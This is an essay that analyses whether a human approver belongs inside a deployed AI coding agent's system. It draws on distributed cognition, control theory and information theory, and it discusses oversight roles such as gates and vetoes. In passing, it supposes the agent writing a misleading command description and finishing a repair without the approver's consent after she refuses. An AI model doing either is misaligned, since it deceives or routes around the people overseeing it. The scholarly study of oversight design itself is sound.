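A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, for example, allow that such systems compute but hold that cognition, as a matter of fact, happens only in brains. Blomberg asks what could support the second half of the computation claim, that whole teams are a proper unit for cognitive science. One candidate is the density of information flow. Hutchins relies on it, and the philosopher John Haugeland worked out a similar test.

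Haugeland's bandwidth test, which builds on the work of Herbert Simon, divides a system into components. Parts belong to the same component if they exchange a great deal of information in ways that are hard to specify, and to separate components if they exchange much less, through well-defined interfaces. Haugeland used the test only to argue that the mind cannot be separated from the body and the world in this way, not to mark out a larger unit.

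The navigation team would count as one unit only if information flowed densely among its members and sparsely between the team and its surroundings. Blomberg points out that the team does not meet this condition, because the telephone line between the bearing takers and the recorder carries little information in a fixed form, making it a narrow, well-defined interface in the middle of the team. He adds that even if the ship's contact with the outside world is narrow, this is probably specific to ships, and a test that worked only on ships would be little help in understanding sociotechnical systems in general.

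Blomberg also considers an indirect argument, based on the philosopher Robert Rupert's view that cognition stays inside the organism but depends so heavily on tools that scientists have to study the two together. Someone who believes that cognition already extends into tools could argue similarly that extended processes depend on a still wider setting, such as the whole team, so the two should be studied together. But if "depends on" means "exchanges a lot of information with", the bandwidth test already counts everything the process depends on as part of it, which leaves no reason to widen the unit. The argument therefore requires another account of dependence, and Blomberg leaves open whether there is one.

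The telephone line is a narrow channel, much like Ana's prompt. If a narrow channel puts her outside the deployed system, it also puts the bearing takers outside the navigation team, although the plotter has nothing to plot without them. An analyst could accept both results, but it seems more sensible to conclude that a steep gradient separates components, as it does in Haugeland's scheme, and that two components can belong to one system. The prompt is then an interface between Ana and the agent, and the analyst needs another reason to count them as one system or two. That reason can come from the system's stated function or from the functional relationships that Hollan and colleagues rely on. If the function is to deliver working software and the agent cannot run the command without Ana, either criterion puts her inside the system.

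Andy Clark, a leading defender of extended cognition, rejects the bandwidth test for a different reason. He argues that a person and an outside resource can form one cognitive system despite a narrow interface, if the person's inner processes have adapted, through learning and practice, to having certain information available outside. On this view, Ana would become more closely integrated with the ticket company's agent as she learned to rely on its descriptions, but the same reliance would lead her to stop checking them.

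### Whether the unit has to be a mind

Blomberg thinks that without the bandwidth test, the case for treating whole teams as cognitive systems rests on the claim about agency. Critics find this claim unnecessary because they can explain how the ship gets its position by describing what each sailor knows and tells the others. The plotter knows where the ship is, so they see no need to add that the team knows it too. Rupert argues that a group would count as a cognitive system only if the representations it used were mental. The numbers in the log and the lines on the chart are conventional signs that sometimes cause mental representations in individual sailors, but according to several well-known theories they are not mental representations themselves.

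Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, proposes to keep the word "cognitive" but drop the talk of minds. He treats "cognition" as a technical term that specialists may define, and counts a system as cognitive if it produces knowledge. On his view, the navigation team qualifies because it keeps producing positions, but only the plotter and perhaps one or two others know the position, and nobody should say that the system believes or remembers anything. Blomberg does not object in principle to redefining the term, but notes that one might call the redefinition arbitrary and redundant, since social scientists already have ways to study organisations. He cites reviews of Hutchins's book by Bruno Latour and Graham Button for this criticism.

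Blomberg tentatively suggests that group agency could be intelligible if a system computes with representations that none of its members uses as representations. The numbers inside a language model are an obvious candidate, because nobody at the ticket company reads them. A critic could answer that these numbers belong to the model alone and don't make the model and Ana together an agent.

The company can leave this dispute unresolved, because a tester can put Ana and the agent in one experiment without assuming that they share a mind. Rupert would study people and their tools together while locating all the cognition in the people, so a unit of analysis can be wider than a mind. Blomberg likewise concludes that following representational states is unproblematic when the aim is to understand a workplace and its technology. Hutchins once insisted that his description of the team as computing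 was literal, but by 2013 he called distributed cognition a perspective that makes no empirical claims, so no experiment could prove or disprove it.

This reply has a drawback, because a perspective that no observation can refute can't establish that Ana is part of the system either. The reply also doesn't defend the bandwidth test, since the telephone line has low bandwidth whether or not anyone calls the navigation team a mind. Once the analyst has chosen a function and a scale, observation can still answer more limited questions, such as which representational states pass through Ana and what would happen to the commands if they didn't.

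### Studies of people working with AI

Recent work on people and AI has used distributed cognition mainly to design better cooperation, and it tends to assume where the system's boundary lies. In *Adopting the Theory of Distributed Cognition for Human-AI Cooperation*, Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2025) analysed how people cooperate in two board games of interest to AI researchers, including how the players use their physical surroundings. They want to learn from human teams how to build an AI teammate. Their theory already treats cognition as spread over people and tools, and they ask how the members of such a group cooperate rather than who belongs to it.

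In the position paper *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) discuss people who supervise machinery from a distance. They use scenarios from automated ports and present no new data. They suggest, for example, that an AI system could negotiate a docking schedule with human operators instead of announcing one, and that operators should be able to inspect and correct the system's memory.

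One of their scenarios raises the question of the boundary, although they don't discuss it. A port loses its connection to the remote operators while several ships are approaching, and the AI system has to manage the docking alone until the connection returns. By Hutchins's reasoning, the operators leave the unit when information stops passing and rejoin it when the connection returns. An analyst who goes by the port's normal function would probably still count them as members who temporarily can't do their jobs. The first description is more useful for a safety test, because a tester who uses it will check what the machine does when nobody can answer it.

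In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar and colleagues (2023) criticise the usual models of automation for considering one person and one machine at a time, and compare the units of analysis that three research traditions would use instead. For distributed cognition, the unit is a network of human and technological actors together with their physical and social surroundings. The joint cognitive systems tradition treats people and machines as a single entity and studies what it achieves rather than how its parts communicate. The third tradition, which studies how work groups reorganise themselves, takes the whole work system, including its environment, as its unit.

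Their hypothetical example shows how wide such a unit can become. A machine plans an ambulance's route. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour, the driver sees a way around through a golf course, and the machine then plans again. Naikar and colleagues count the colleague as involved in planning the route, even though this person may not know that the ambulance exists. By that standard, Ana is clearly part of the system, but so is anyone at the next desk who mentions the server move within her earshot. This unit suits designers who want to support improvisation, but it is too wide for a company that has to specify whom to include in a test.

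Naikar and colleagues also find a weakness in Hutchins's traces as a basis for design. His step-by-step record of a position fix probably holds only for the occasion he observed. It does not cover another incident he witnessed, in which the ship's gyrocompass failed and the team reorganised its work. A trace also describes work with existing equipment, which is a serious limitation when the equipment changes as fast as AI does. The trace of Ana's approval has both problems. It describes one command on one afternoon, and it would be out of date as soon as she set the harness to run database resets without her approval.

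## Testing who controls what

Ana and the agent exchange little information, but that doesn't decide whether they are one system or two, because a system can have a narrow channel inside it. The control criterion relies instead on the fact that her answer affects what happens next. Researchers in human factors, machine learning, safety engineering and AI oversight have each based a test on control, but they disagree about whose control matters. Applying their tests to Ana is again an extrapolation.

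### Keeping a joint system in control

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded the joint cognitive systems tradition. They define a cognitive system as one that can "modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" for anti-entropic ends, which roughly means keeping things from drifting into disorder (quoted in Bade, *Cognitive systems*, 2008). Hollnagel says more plainly that such a system can control what it does. A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of them cognitive. A person using an artefact is therefore a joint system, but a person alone is not (Baxter, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, 2011).

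Hollnagel and Woods consider staying in control more important than producing something. A tightrope walker produces nothing, but she is in control as long as she keeps her balance. Kroes and colleagues instead start from the function a system serves.

Their 2005 book places something inside the joint system if it is important for the system's ability to stay in control and the system can effectively control it. Something important that the system can't control, such as the weather during a flight, belongs to the environment.

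Ana is important for control if she sometimes stops a bad command. Whether the system can control her depends on where the analyst starts. An analyst who starts from the model and the harness would place her in the environment, because they determine when she gets a prompt and what it shows her, but not what she answers. An analyst who starts from the company's whole software operation would place her inside the system, because the company can train her and limit her prompts. The test requires a starting point but doesn't supply one. Hollnagel and Woods would be unlikely to start from the machine alone, since they mostly study people and machines together, but starting from both already comes close to including her.

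Writers in this tradition acknowledge that analysts choose where to draw the system's boundary. For Baxter, the boundary depends on the purpose of the joint system and the focus of the analysis. The 1995 chapter *Work with technology* calls the decision about how much to include "entirely pragmatic", and notes that analysts often have to look beyond the control room to management, training, safety policies and software design.

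The same chapter defines an operator as the person in charge of controlling the system and responsible for its performance. Ana's prompt gives her little of that authority. In a passage Bade quotes, Hollnagel and Woods warn that an interface with a few fixed choices makes people behave like automata and serves the designer's purposes instead of the operator's. Ana can say no and add a comment, but she can't easily find out what else the agent might have done. She can therefore be inside the joint system but control only a small part of it.

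Recent frameworks for AI still treat the human and the AI as a joint unit, but add that the human should lead. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) presents a framework by Xu in which a person and an AI work together as two cognitive agents and the person leads. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also treats the human–AI team as one unit of analysis and leaves the final decision to the human. These are design recommendations, and a joint system may not follow them, as when Ana approves every prompt within two seconds.

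### What the agent cannot change at will

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a much stricter rule. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) assigns to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. This usually puts parts of the machine itself outside the agent, including a robot's motors and sensors and whatever computes its reward. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, since someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still struggle to solve it.

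By this rule, Ana is part of the environment. The model can write any description, including a misleading one, but it can't make her press the key. She would still be part of the environment if she approved everything, because Sutton and Barto place even reliable motors outside the agent.

The rule also places the harness, the permission settings and the code files outside the agent, though all of them belong to the deployed AI system on any ordinary understanding. Sutton and Barto's rule marks the boundary of a single decision-maker, and one system can contain several. In their example, a complicated robot may contain many agents, and a high-level agent's decisions are part of what a lower-level agent faces. So Ana can be in the agent's environment and still be part of the deployed AI system.

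The mathematics of this approach doesn't even show which side is the agent. Write aₜ for the agent's output in round t and oₜ for what comes back. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each output, given everything so far, and the environment μ does the same for each reply. The probability of a whole exchange of n rounds is then

P(a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁) · μ(oₜ | a₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ)

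where the product runs over all rounds. Both factors are rules for producing the next item from the earlier ones. An analyst can therefore swap the labels and lose nothing except the order of moves. Ana becomes an agent whose actions are "yes" and "no", and the model in its harness becomes the environment that sends her prompts. Naming a reward for one side breaks the symmetry, but then the analyst has decided in advance whose goals to study.

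### Whether behaviour would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose finding agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not change if the pipe were wider.

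Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and because of ice it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1. The two chances change places, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. Kenton and colleagues represent this with an extra variable for each ordinary one, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on the others. One of the extra variables is the mouse's decision rule and another is the probability that the cheese is on the right. If changing the second changes the first, they draw an arrow between them.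 Their algorithm then uses such arrows to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

A frozen policy usually fails the test because the system has to be able to learn of the change. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy generally fails the test, but the policy together with its training process passes. By this reasoning, the agent in the ticket company's software would extend back to the AI developer's training process, including the raters' choices.

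This conclusion fits a language model less well than the policies Kenton and colleagues had in mind. The model's weights are also frozen, but it can respond to a description of changed circumstances. If Ben writes in the instruction file that a certain command now deletes a database, the model will usually choose another command. Within that session, it adapts much as a person would if told the same thing. Without the description, both the model and Ana continue as before.

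The server move at the ticket company was this kind of change because the same reset command had a different effect afterward. Both Ana and the model could pass the adaptation test after a clear warning and still fail to protect the database if no warning came.

The test identifies Ana as an agent, but it doesn't show whether she and the model make up one system. It is more informative about the whole arrangement. The model and the harness alone will not adapt to a server move that nobody describes to them. The arrangement that includes Ben will adapt, because he would eventually correct the file, although in this case the correction came too late.

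### People as controllers

Safety engineers instead include people because people direct what machines do. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control rather than reliability. Her basic model is a control structure, a hierarchy in which each controller directs the level below and receives feedback from it. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and each has a "process model", a representation of the state of whatever it controls. If that model is wrong, an accident can happen even when every component works as designed.

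At the ticket company, management directs Ana and Ben, Ana controls which risky commands the agent can run, and the agent acts on the software and the databases. Ana is part of the analysed system whether she reads her prompts well or badly. If she approved the reset believing the address led to a test copy, her process model contained the same error as the model's information. An analyst using Leveson's approach would look for the feedback that could have corrected both.

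Leveson and Thomas's handbook lists four ways a control action can be unsafe, and Ana's decisions can be unsafe in all four. She can approve a destructive command, or withhold approval from one that would stop damage already under way. She can give a necessary approval too late. She can also leave a standing permission in force after it stops being safe, which would fit the handbook's category of actions applied for too long.

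Leveson's structures, however, can include managers, suppliers and regulators, so appearing in the diagram doesn't show whether something is part of the AI system or part of the organisation around it. Hollnagel and Lind offer a narrower scheme with three parts: the process that needs control, the controller, and an environment that causes disturbances. They state the control problem in the same terms whether the controller is a person, a computer or both. Under their scheme, Ana and the agent could share the controller's role, while the booking software would be the process and the server move a disturbance.

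To share that role, Ana needs a chance to do something. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, divide such chances into the points at which the operator can perceive what is going on, decide, and act. They also track when each point comes relative to the process. For Ana, all three fall between the appearance of the prompt and her keystroke. Emptying a database may take a second, so by the time she perceives the result, she can no longer do anything useful.

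### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, narrow the question to what a person contributes to a particular output. They object that "human in the loop" covers both an annotator who supplies labels requested by a learning program and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They consider systems in operation and define a person's role relative to a decision process, P, whose output can be anything from a prediction to an action.

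- A person is **in the loop** of P if P cannot effectively produce an output in any way without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this contribution a gate.
- A person is **on the loop** of P if P by default always produces an output without that person, but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override the output, or to change P itself. Baum and Laux call this power a switch.

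"By default" means that nobody outside the process intervenes. A gate and a switch differ in what happens when Ana goes to lunch and leaves her screen on. The command waits until she comes back if her approval is a gate, but runs if she only has a switch.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a well-known scale of automation in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out automatically. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them, because silence stops the process at level 5 and lets it continue at level 6.

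A mandatory sign-off is a gate, even if the person gives it routinely, because every output of the process depends on it. A person with a switch can intervene in a process that doesn't need a sign-off, and is necessary only for the outputs they change. If they watch and decide not to intervene, they make no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux still see value in the watching, because the person would have stopped a faulty output.

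In Manual mode, then, Ana is a gate for the process of running a risky command, and Baum and Laux place her inside that process. If the company instead gave her thirty seconds to object, Baum and Laux would place her outside it. But they draw their boundary around a decision process, and the deployed AI system may be larger, so Ana could be outside the process and still be part of the system.

Their definition of a gate makes more sense when applied to the job of approver than to the employee who holds it. If a colleague can answer the prompt when Ana is away, commands can run without her, so she isn't a gate if the definition is read literally, even though the harness still waits for somebody to answer.

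### How the process is delimited

Baum and Laux's own example is a self-driving car, in which one driver has several roles at once.

| Process | What the driver can do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the destination | The car cannot set or change it without the driver | Gate |
| Changing lanes | The car waits for the driver to confirm | Gate |
| Rerouting around traffic | The car proceeds, but the driver can override it | Switch |
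| Emergency braking, in the moment | Nothing, because the car brakes too fast | No real-time role |
| Emergency braking, over the car's life | Adjust how easily the brakes trigger | Switch, used in advance |

Nobody can therefore say whether the driver is in the loop of "the car". Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau's *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* describes a similar situation but treats driver and car as one joint system throughout. It divides driving into four simultaneous control loops: tracking (keeping speed and lane position from moment to moment), regulating (choosing a target speed and a position relative to other traffic), monitoring (following the state of the car and its surroundings) and targeting (choosing the destination). The joint system has effective control only if it is in control on all four loops.

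When an active safety function such as automatic braking starts, Hollnagel and colleagues treat it as a disturbance in the tracking loop that spreads to regulating and perhaps to monitoring. They still count the driver as part of the joint driver-car unit during the half-second in which the car acts alone. Baum and Laux's account is more useful for determining whether the driver could have stopped the braking, but understanding what the driver does next, with the car suddenly at a standstill in traffic, requires the joint unit.

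Ana's role changes with the process in the same way. She is a gate for running the reset command but not for proposing it, because the model has already written the command when the prompt appears. Whether she is a gate for repairing the failed test depends on what the agent can do after she refuses. If it finds a repair that uses only permitted commands, it can finish the job without her consent.

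Over a whole afternoon's work, she fits neither definition. Some commands run without her, so she isn't a gate. She isn't a switch either, because the process doesn't always produce an output by default, and some commands never run if she stays silent. Baum and Laux's two roles don't cover every case, and an analyst has to sort the afternoon's commands by kind before applying the roles.

### Correction during, after and before the event

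The people outside a process differ in when they can correct it. In synchronous correction, someone watches the process and can intervene before an output takes effect. In asynchronous correction, someone reviews what has already happened, for example in a weekly audit, and changes how the process behaves in future. In anticipatory correction, someone sets limits on the process before it runs.

Review is synchronous if it can still stop each decision, however much time has passed. For example, a company's review is synchronous if the company holds a day's decisions until someone has reviewed them all. Only synchronous correction can make a person necessary for a particular output in Baum and Laux's sense, because the other two kinds act on the process as a whole.

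Anticipatory correction resembles ordinary design, which also limits what a system can do later. Baum and Laux distinguish the two by three conditions. The correction must concern a process already in service, fit a specific setting in which someone uses the system, and leave that person able to review the results and revise the limits, since a decision that nobody can revisit is design. When Ana tells the harness not to ask again about commands of a certain form, she approves the current command and removes the approval step for later ones. She keeps anticipatory control over those later commands as long as she can withdraw the permission.

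Baum and Laux expect this kind of control to matter more for AI agents, which may act too fast and too often for anyone to judge each action. The person in control instead has to judge whether the limits on future actions are adequate, and they can misjudge this even if every action they check seems harmless. For example, a permission that was safe for the old servers may be unsafe for the new ones.

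### Judgment formed beside the machine or through it

A gate can be a very weak check if the person behind it sees only what the machine presents. Baum and Laux therefore add a second distinction, independent of the causal one. Human judgment is complementary if the person could in principle have reached it by independent means, and hybrid if it could not have had the same content without the machine's representations.

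Complementary and hybrid judgment can both occur at a gate, a point where a process cannot go ahead without a person, as in sentencing or surgery. A judge who weighs a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend against the facts of the case has complementary judgment. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer-generated overlay has hybrid judgment.

The same holds for switches. An operator who watches warehouse robots on camera and steps in when something looks wrong forms a complementary judgment. Baum and Laux illustrate a hybrid judgment with a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the system's predictions have changed what the clinician recognises as dangerous, and that change persists even when they overrule an alert.

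Ana's judgment is complementary by this test if she can look up the address in a current list of servers. In practice, she may drift towards the clinician's position as she comes to rely on the agent's descriptions. According to Bade, Hollnagel and Woods described a related danger: a tool that interprets the process for operators, rather than amplifying what they can do, may leave them with shallow knowledge that depends on how the machine presents things. Ana's keystroke is a gate in both cases, but only an independent look at the server would have given her a reason to refuse.

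### Running a process and overseeing it

Baum and Laux count a person as a human overseer only if they are systematically prepared to monitor a process, and in a position to monitor it and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce risks substantially. On their account, oversight is always a corrective role, which matters for legal duties of oversight. A person who must approve every decision but does so without looking acts as a gate and provides no oversight.

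One person can still be both a gate and a switch, though strictly not for the same process, because a gated process can't proceed without her and a process with a switch can. Ana can be a gate for single commands and a switch for the session, which she can interrupt. Baum and Laux warn of a conflict between such roles. As a gate, she takes part in the work and her colleagues are waiting for her to let it continue, but as an overseer she should be ready to doubt it and stop it. Handling every request makes her familiar with the agent, but it may also leave her without the distance she needs to judge it, and people who work with automation tend to trust it too readily.

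Where one person has to do both, Baum and Laux propose two remedies. The company can give part of the oversight to somebody else, who looks at patterns across many decisions or at compliance with the rules. At the ticket company, such a person might notice that Ana had approved eleven resets in a week and ask why. The company can also design the software to reveal disagreements. The harness could prompt Ana to name the database she expects the command to affect, then compare her answer with the server's record. Baum and Laux don't expect either remedy to remove the conflict.

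Replacing the gate with a switch would not obviously help. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which argued that automation often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it. Someone who only watches has to stay alert without the engagement of taking part. Gates also have an advantage that Baum and Laux do not emphasize. If the operator is absent, an agent that needs her approval stops, while one that she can only switch off keeps running. A company may therefore prefer a gate for a command that could erase four hours of orders, even if the operator is often bored.

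### Why the tests disagree

Comparing the approval prompt with the thirty-second veto shows how much the tests differ. The rest of Ana's job is the same in both columns.

| Test | Ana must approve | Ana has thirty seconds to veto |
|---|---|---|
| Important for control, and controllable by the joint system | Inside, if the analysis starts from the company's operation | The same |
| Beyond what the agent can change at will | Environment | Environment |
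| Acts as a controller in the analysed system | Inside | Inside |
| Necessary for the process to produce an output | Inside the process of running a command | Outside it |
| Would adapt if actions had different effects | An agent, with membership undecided | The same |

The disagreement comes partly from looking at control in different directions. Sutton and Barto's rule concerns the agent's power over Ana, which is small, while Leveson's structures concern her considerable power over the agent. Hollnagel and Woods ask whether a larger unit can control Ana, and the answer depends on how large they make that unit.

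Being necessary for an output, having power over it, and adapting to consequences are different relations that can be mistaken for one. Suppose a night clerk has to press a key before each command can run, but cannot see the commands. The clerk is necessary for every output but cannot tell a good one from a bad one. The head of engineering can shut the agent down at any moment, and so has power over the output but is not necessary for it. A ticket buyer who would go elsewhere if bookings began to disappear adapts to the consequences of buying, but has no say over any command.

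Ana had all three relations to the database reset. The command needed her approval, she could have refused it, and she would presumably have refused if she had known what it would do. She seems not to have known that the address was live, and no test of control measures how much of that information reached her.

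## Measuring the flow of information

An analyst can measure how much information reached Ana in bits, a unit from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers have since used bits to look for the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. Their methods quantify the idea behind the bandwidth test, that a system exchanges more information within itself than with the outside.

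### Coins and bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a variable before seeing its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 3 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.194 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. H(X) is the uncertainty about X before Y is known, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. If a friend flips a fair coin and truthfully reports the result, the report carries 1 bit of information about the coin, but it carries none if the friend makes up the answer without looking.

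Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. Suppose the friend tosses a penny and a dime, and you want to know whether they match. You learn nothing about this from the penny alone, since the dime could be either way up. But if you have already seen the dime, the penny gives you the answer, which is a full bit of information. As James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) point out in *Information Flows?*, conditioning on a third variable can reveal a dependence as well as remove that variable's influence.

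### Two ways to divide a prediction

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that a biological individual is an aggregate that carries information from its own past into its future. They wanted a definition that doesn't rely on a cell wall or a body, since such boundaries don't settle cases like an ant colony, whose members are physically separate, or a virus, which can copy itself only with a host cell's machinery. Individuality in this sense comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others. In principle, researchers could use the method on unfamiliar forms of life, such as those on another planet.

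Let S be the present state of a candidate system, E the present state of its environment, and S′ the system's next state. Together, S and E carry a certain amount of information about S′, and Krakauer and colleagues divide it in two ways:

I(S,E;S′) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

I(S,E;S′) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

The upper line is a system-first division, which attributes to the system everything its own state predicts and to the environment only what the environment adds. The lower line is an environment-first division, which does the reverse. Both are mathematically correct. Krakauer and colleagues associate a high I(S′;S) with organisms, which carry much of what they need inside them, and a high I(S′;S|E) with colonies such as those of microbes, which persist through constant exchange with their surroundings.

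If I(S′;E|S) is zero, the system is informationally closed, meaning that someone who knows its present state can't predict its next state any better by also looking at the environment. The environment may still affect the system, as long as the effect is predictable from the system's own state. Suppose Ana refused every command containing the word "delete" and approved all others. Her answer would determine whether a command ran, but anyone who had read the command could predict her answer. If the command is part of the system's state, the system is informationally closed with respect to Ana and she adds zero bits, although she would still be a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

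### An operator who sometimes flips the plan

A toy case shows how much the two divisions can differ. It applies the formulas of Krakauer and colleagues to a situation they do not discuss.

A plan is one fair bit, M, where 1 means "reset the database" and 0 means "leave it alone". An operator, O, flips M with probability q, independently of its value, and the result is M′. H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

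In the system-first division, M′ is a fair bit, so its entropy is 1 bit. Someone who knows the plan still has H(q) bits of uncertainty about whether the operator flipped it. The division therefore assigns 1 − H(q) bits to the plan and H(q) bits to the operator. At q = 0.03, that is 0.806 bits for the plan and 0.194 for the operator.

In the environment-first division, the analyst starts with the operator. Someone who knows that the operator flipped the plan, but not what the plan was, still finds both outcomes equally likely. The analyst therefore assigns 0 bits to the operator and the whole bit to the plan.

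| Chance of a flip | System first: plan | System first: operator | Environment first: plan | Environment first: operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.806 | 0.194 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score in the system-first division, although she adds only noise. An operator who reverses every plan scores zero, the same as one who never intervenes, because both are perfectly predictable. The 0.194 bits therefore measure how hard it is to predict the operator's decision from the plan, regardless of whether her reversals improve the outcome.

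### Moving the operator inside

Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding the boundary by moving variables from the environment into the system and checking whether the environment then determines the system less. Write D for the part that moves inside and R for the environment that remains. The environment's contribution changes from I(S′;E|S) to

I(S′;E|S) − I(S′;D|S) + I(D′;R|D,S,S′)

The subtracted term is the influence that is now internal. The last term is the influence of the remaining environment on the new part.

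In the toy case, moving the operator inside the system removes 0.194 bits of inflow. If nothing outside helps to predict her next decision, the last term is zero and the enlarged system is closed. But if a supervisor tells her each time whether to flip the plan, the last term is also 0.194 bits, so including her without the supervisor does not reduce the inflow. At the ticket company, moving Ana inside would likewise add inflow from whatever influences her answers, such as a colleague's warning about the servers.

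This procedure has no natural stopping point, because Krakauer and colleagues show that both of their measures of individuality can only rise or stay the same as the system grows. On these measures, the whole ticket company always scores at least as high as the agent and Ana. They conclude that finding an exact boundary requires a penalty for size, but they do not specify one. There are also many possible boundaries to compare. According to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, an analyst can divide n variables into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which gives 62 ways for the six media in the trace of the database reset and more than a million for twenty variables.

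A boundary that passes such a test may still not match what people ordinarily call the environment. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the theory to simulated ecosystems and counts the species outside an individual as that individual's environment, but the model leaves out the physical conditions that are also part of the natural environment. Similarly, an analyst who records only commands and answers will not find that the company's staffing policy belongs to the system.

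### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The 0.194 bits on which the two divisions disagree are synergy, information that the plan and the operator carry only as a pair. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates synergy from the other kinds of information that two sources can carry about a result. Unique information is available from only one source, and redundant information is available from either. For a system and its environment, the parts fit together like this:

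I(S′;S) = redundant + unique to S

I(S′;E) = redundant + unique to E

I(S′;E|S) = synergistic + unique to E

I(S′;S|E) = synergistic + unique to S

Each division thus gives the redundant information to the side it counts first and the synergistic information to the other side. In the toy case, an analyst who knows only whether the operator flipped the plan learns nothing about the result, so no information is redundant or unique to the operator. The plan has 0.806 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.194 bits are synergistic. An earlier version of the theory, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), gives the standard example of synergy as the "exclusive or" function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The toy case with q = 0.5 is an instance of this function.

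The decomposition has four unknowns, but the measured quantities give only three independent equations. Researchers therefore have to add a definition, usually of redundancy, and have proposed many. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that all decompositions without negative parts agree if one of the sources, on its own, carries no information about the result. The toy case meets this condition.

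An approval prompt usually does not. A command runs only if the agent proposes it and Ana approves it, which makes the prompt what logicians call an AND gate. Van Santen and colleagues work through an AND gate whose two inputs are each "yes" half the time. Each input alone carries 0.311 bits about the output, and the two together carry 0.811. The redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits:

| | Lowest redundancy | Highest redundancy |
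|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0.311 |
| Unique to each input | 0.311 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0.189 | 0.5 |

Ana refuses far less than half the time, so her own figures would differ. One analyst could still report from the same log that she makes a unique contribution and another that she makes none, without either making a mistake. Van Santen and colleagues recommend publishing the width of the range with any result and choosing the definition least favourable to the claim. Someone who claims that Ana has unique information should therefore use the definition that gives the highest redundancy.

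### Information from people and AI together

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) apply the decomposition to people who work with AI. Studies often compare people who have an AI system with people who don't, but better results with AI may only mean that people copied its answers. Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should claim a human-AI pair is more than the sum of its parts only if the pair has synergistic information about the outcome.

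Their evidence comes from an earlier study by Riedl and Weidmann, which measured how well people answered questions alone and with an AI. They argue by elimination:

- Unique information from the AI cannot explain the gains on questions that the AI could not answer alone, and people improved on those too.
- Redundant information cannot explain gains on questions that people also could not answer alone. People changed a wrong answer to a right one on 31–38 percent of the hardest questions, compared with 17–19 percent of the easiest.
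- Unique human information is an unlikely explanation, because the ability to work with the AI was statistically distinct from the ability to answer alone.

The remaining improvement is their evidence of synergy. The earlier study also estimated synergy directly and found it positive. But Riedl and Rosas count it as synergy even when the AI merely reminds someone of a fact they already knew, because the knowledge affects the answer only when the person and the AI are both present. Their result therefore shows that the pair did something neither did alone, but not how much of this was new knowledge.

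Synergy also can't establish whether two things belong to one system. With a perfect cipher, a coded message and its key together reveal the text, while neither reveals anything about it alone. This is true even if a spy has the message and the enemy army has the key. Synergy is still a reason for an analyst to record both sources, since studying each one separately would miss part of what determines the result.

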